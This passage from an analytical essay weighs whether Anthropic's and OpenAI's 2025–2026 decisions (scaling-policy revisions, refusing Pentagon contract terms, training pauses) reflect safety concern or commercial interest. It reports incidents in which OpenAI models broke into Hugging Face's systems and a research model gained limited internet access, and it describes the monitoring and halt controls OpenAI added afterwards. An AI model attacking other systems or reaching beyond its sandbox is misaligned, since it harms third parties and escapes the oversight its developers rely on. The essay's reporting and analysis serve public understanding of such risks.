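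If Anthropic always changed its safety thresholds to avoid reaching them, it probably wouldn't have announced that it had reached one. But the announcement demanded little of the company. The revised policy responds to the threshold mostly with monitoring, security research and reports, and a company about to sell shares can get into trouble for hiding that it has reached one. The delay in pretraining that followed 20 days later was a larger sacrifice. The policy doesn't appear to have required the delay, although the current text says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in some cases, which it doesn't list.

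Overall, the policy probably brought some safeguards forward in 2025. No public evidence shows that its promise to pause ever delayed a model.

### The limits that Anthropic would not drop

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic introduced a version of Claude for national security customers in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract the next month. The two sides then fell out over the terms of the contract, which was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond those in law. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

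The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. These rulings concern the government's powers and conduct, so they are little help in judging why Anthropic refused.

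The Fudan analysis takes the sceptical view that Anthropic uses limits on military work to build a reputation for responsibility that strengthens its market position. The direct cost was also small, since the contract was worth at most about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2025. Refusing may also have helped the company keep its staff, because many AI researchers would object to building autonomous weapons.

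Anthropic's defenders can point to the much larger cost of the designation, which threatened its business with every company that supplies the Pentagon. Eight months later, the company still listed the dispute among the risks in its share prospectus, as Nolan reported. Amodei's emails to the Pentagon also help the company's case, because they show that he kept to his limits in private, where he could have traded them away. The claim that he meant what he said therefore passes a demanding hoop test.

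Anthropic's persistence is also evidence, though weaker than it seems. Whatever Amodei expected at first, by October he knew the consequences, and Anthropic was still in court with its limits in place. But after such a public stand, giving in would have damaged the company's reputation with customers and staff, and that potential damage had grown along with the losses from holding out.

The stated reasons for the refusal concern what the military might do with Claude and have little to do with rivals, which makes the refusal easier to interpret than the company's other decisions. It is still hard to tell which concern the refusal reveals. Objecting to autonomous weapons may reflect a fear that AI models are unreliable or hard to control, which is a safety concern in the usual sense. Objecting to mass surveillance is mainly about civil liberties, and a company with no fear of AI catastrophe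 could object for the same reason.

If Anthropic had been interested only in money, it would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms or found a vague compromise. Its refusal is the best evidence among the decisions examined here that it put principle ahead of revenue, though it is weaker evidence that the principle was concern about catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, about a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also had early evidence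 that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

In its second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

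OpenAI has a good case that these were real sacrifices. It described "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It also kept its largest run on hold to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, which goes beyond repairing a network.

But a company with no interest in preventing catastrophes would also stop to repair a system that had let its models attack another company, because a second attack might bring lawsuits or new regulation. OpenAI also had to keep its researchers. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, said he thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and argued that its troubles with its own researchers would have been worse without a pause.

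If executives paused training because their researchers were worried, concern for safety still caused the pause, even if the executives didn't share it. With the same executives but indifferent researchers, OpenAI might have carried on training. The pause would therefore be weaker evidence that the executives' next promise can be trusted than that a worried staff can restrain a lab.

The September pause is the better evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that after August, OpenAI's rules required staff to stop a training run if they couldn't dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. About a month later, OpenAI stopped far more than one run over an incident that it said involved only limited access. If the new rules led to that decision, OpenAI kept a recent promise when doing so was expensive. But the pause was closer to an ordinary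 emergency response if the executives feared that the model had done more than they disclosed.

The dates make it hard to doubt that safety incidents were the immediate cause of both pauses. A purely commercial OpenAI would probably have paused too, though perhaps for days instead of weeks. The hold on the largest run is the best chance to distinguish safety concerns from commercial motives. If the run was otherwise ready to start in July, the hold is good evidence of safety concerns, but if the chips or the training data weren't ready, OpenAI gave up nothing by waiting.

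### Rivals as reasons

The labs cite their rivals when explaining their own decisions. Amodei says he held Claude back in 2022 because of how other companies might respond. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of what rivals might do if it kept the promise. Process tracing can't avoid interference between companies by staying inside one of them, because the executives were already thinking about the others. But it can show which way the influence ran. A memo that read "we can't wait, because OpenAI won't" would show this, whereas the dates on which five companies published safety frameworks don't show who was copying whom.

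An appendix to Anthropic's current policy makes its decisions to delay a model depend partly on its competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' precautions once there is strong evidence that all of them have strong ones. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay. A future delay under these rules would have two causes, Anthropic's safety concerns and its rivals' behaviour, and might not happen if either were absent.

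Labs can also use their rivals as a convenient excuse for being less careful, since outsiders can seldom check what executives believed about those rivals. One test is whether a lab that blames its rivals becomes more careful after they do. OpenAI paused in August and September, and Anthropic delayed its own pretraining in November. This order is consistent with Anthropic responding to OpenAI, but Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public and faced protests outside its offices. Records of Anthropic's internal discussions from October would show whether OpenAI's pauses came up.

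The table gives a verdict on each motive counterfactual and the document that would do most to change it.

| Decision | What the lab would probably have done without its safety concern | Main reason for doubt | Missing document that would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds Claude back in 2022 | Launched somewhat sooner, perhaps by only a few weeks | Claude may not have been ready, and few people expected chatbots to be so valuable | Notes from summer 2022 estimating the earliest launch date and the revenue at stake |
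| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos in 2026 | Restricted it as well, but perhaps for a shorter time or with looser safeguards | Fear of lawsuits and a wish for publicity could also explain the restriction | Legal advice from before April 2026, showing whether executives restricted the model more than their lawyers asked |
| Anthropic revises its scaling policy, 2023–2026 | Added some safeguards later in 2025, and still dropped the promise to pause | A sincerely worried lab might also refuse to pause alone | The first written proposal to drop the promise, with any forecast of which model it would have stopped |
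| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms in 2026 | Accepted them or found a vague compromise | The limits also protected its reputation and its staff's loyalty, and one of them concerns civil liberties | An estimate, made before the refusal, of what each choice would cost |
| OpenAI pauses training twice in 2026 | Paused as well, but probably for less time | Legal risk and worried researchers gave it other reasons to stop | The schedule for its largest training run as it stood before the Hugging Face attack |
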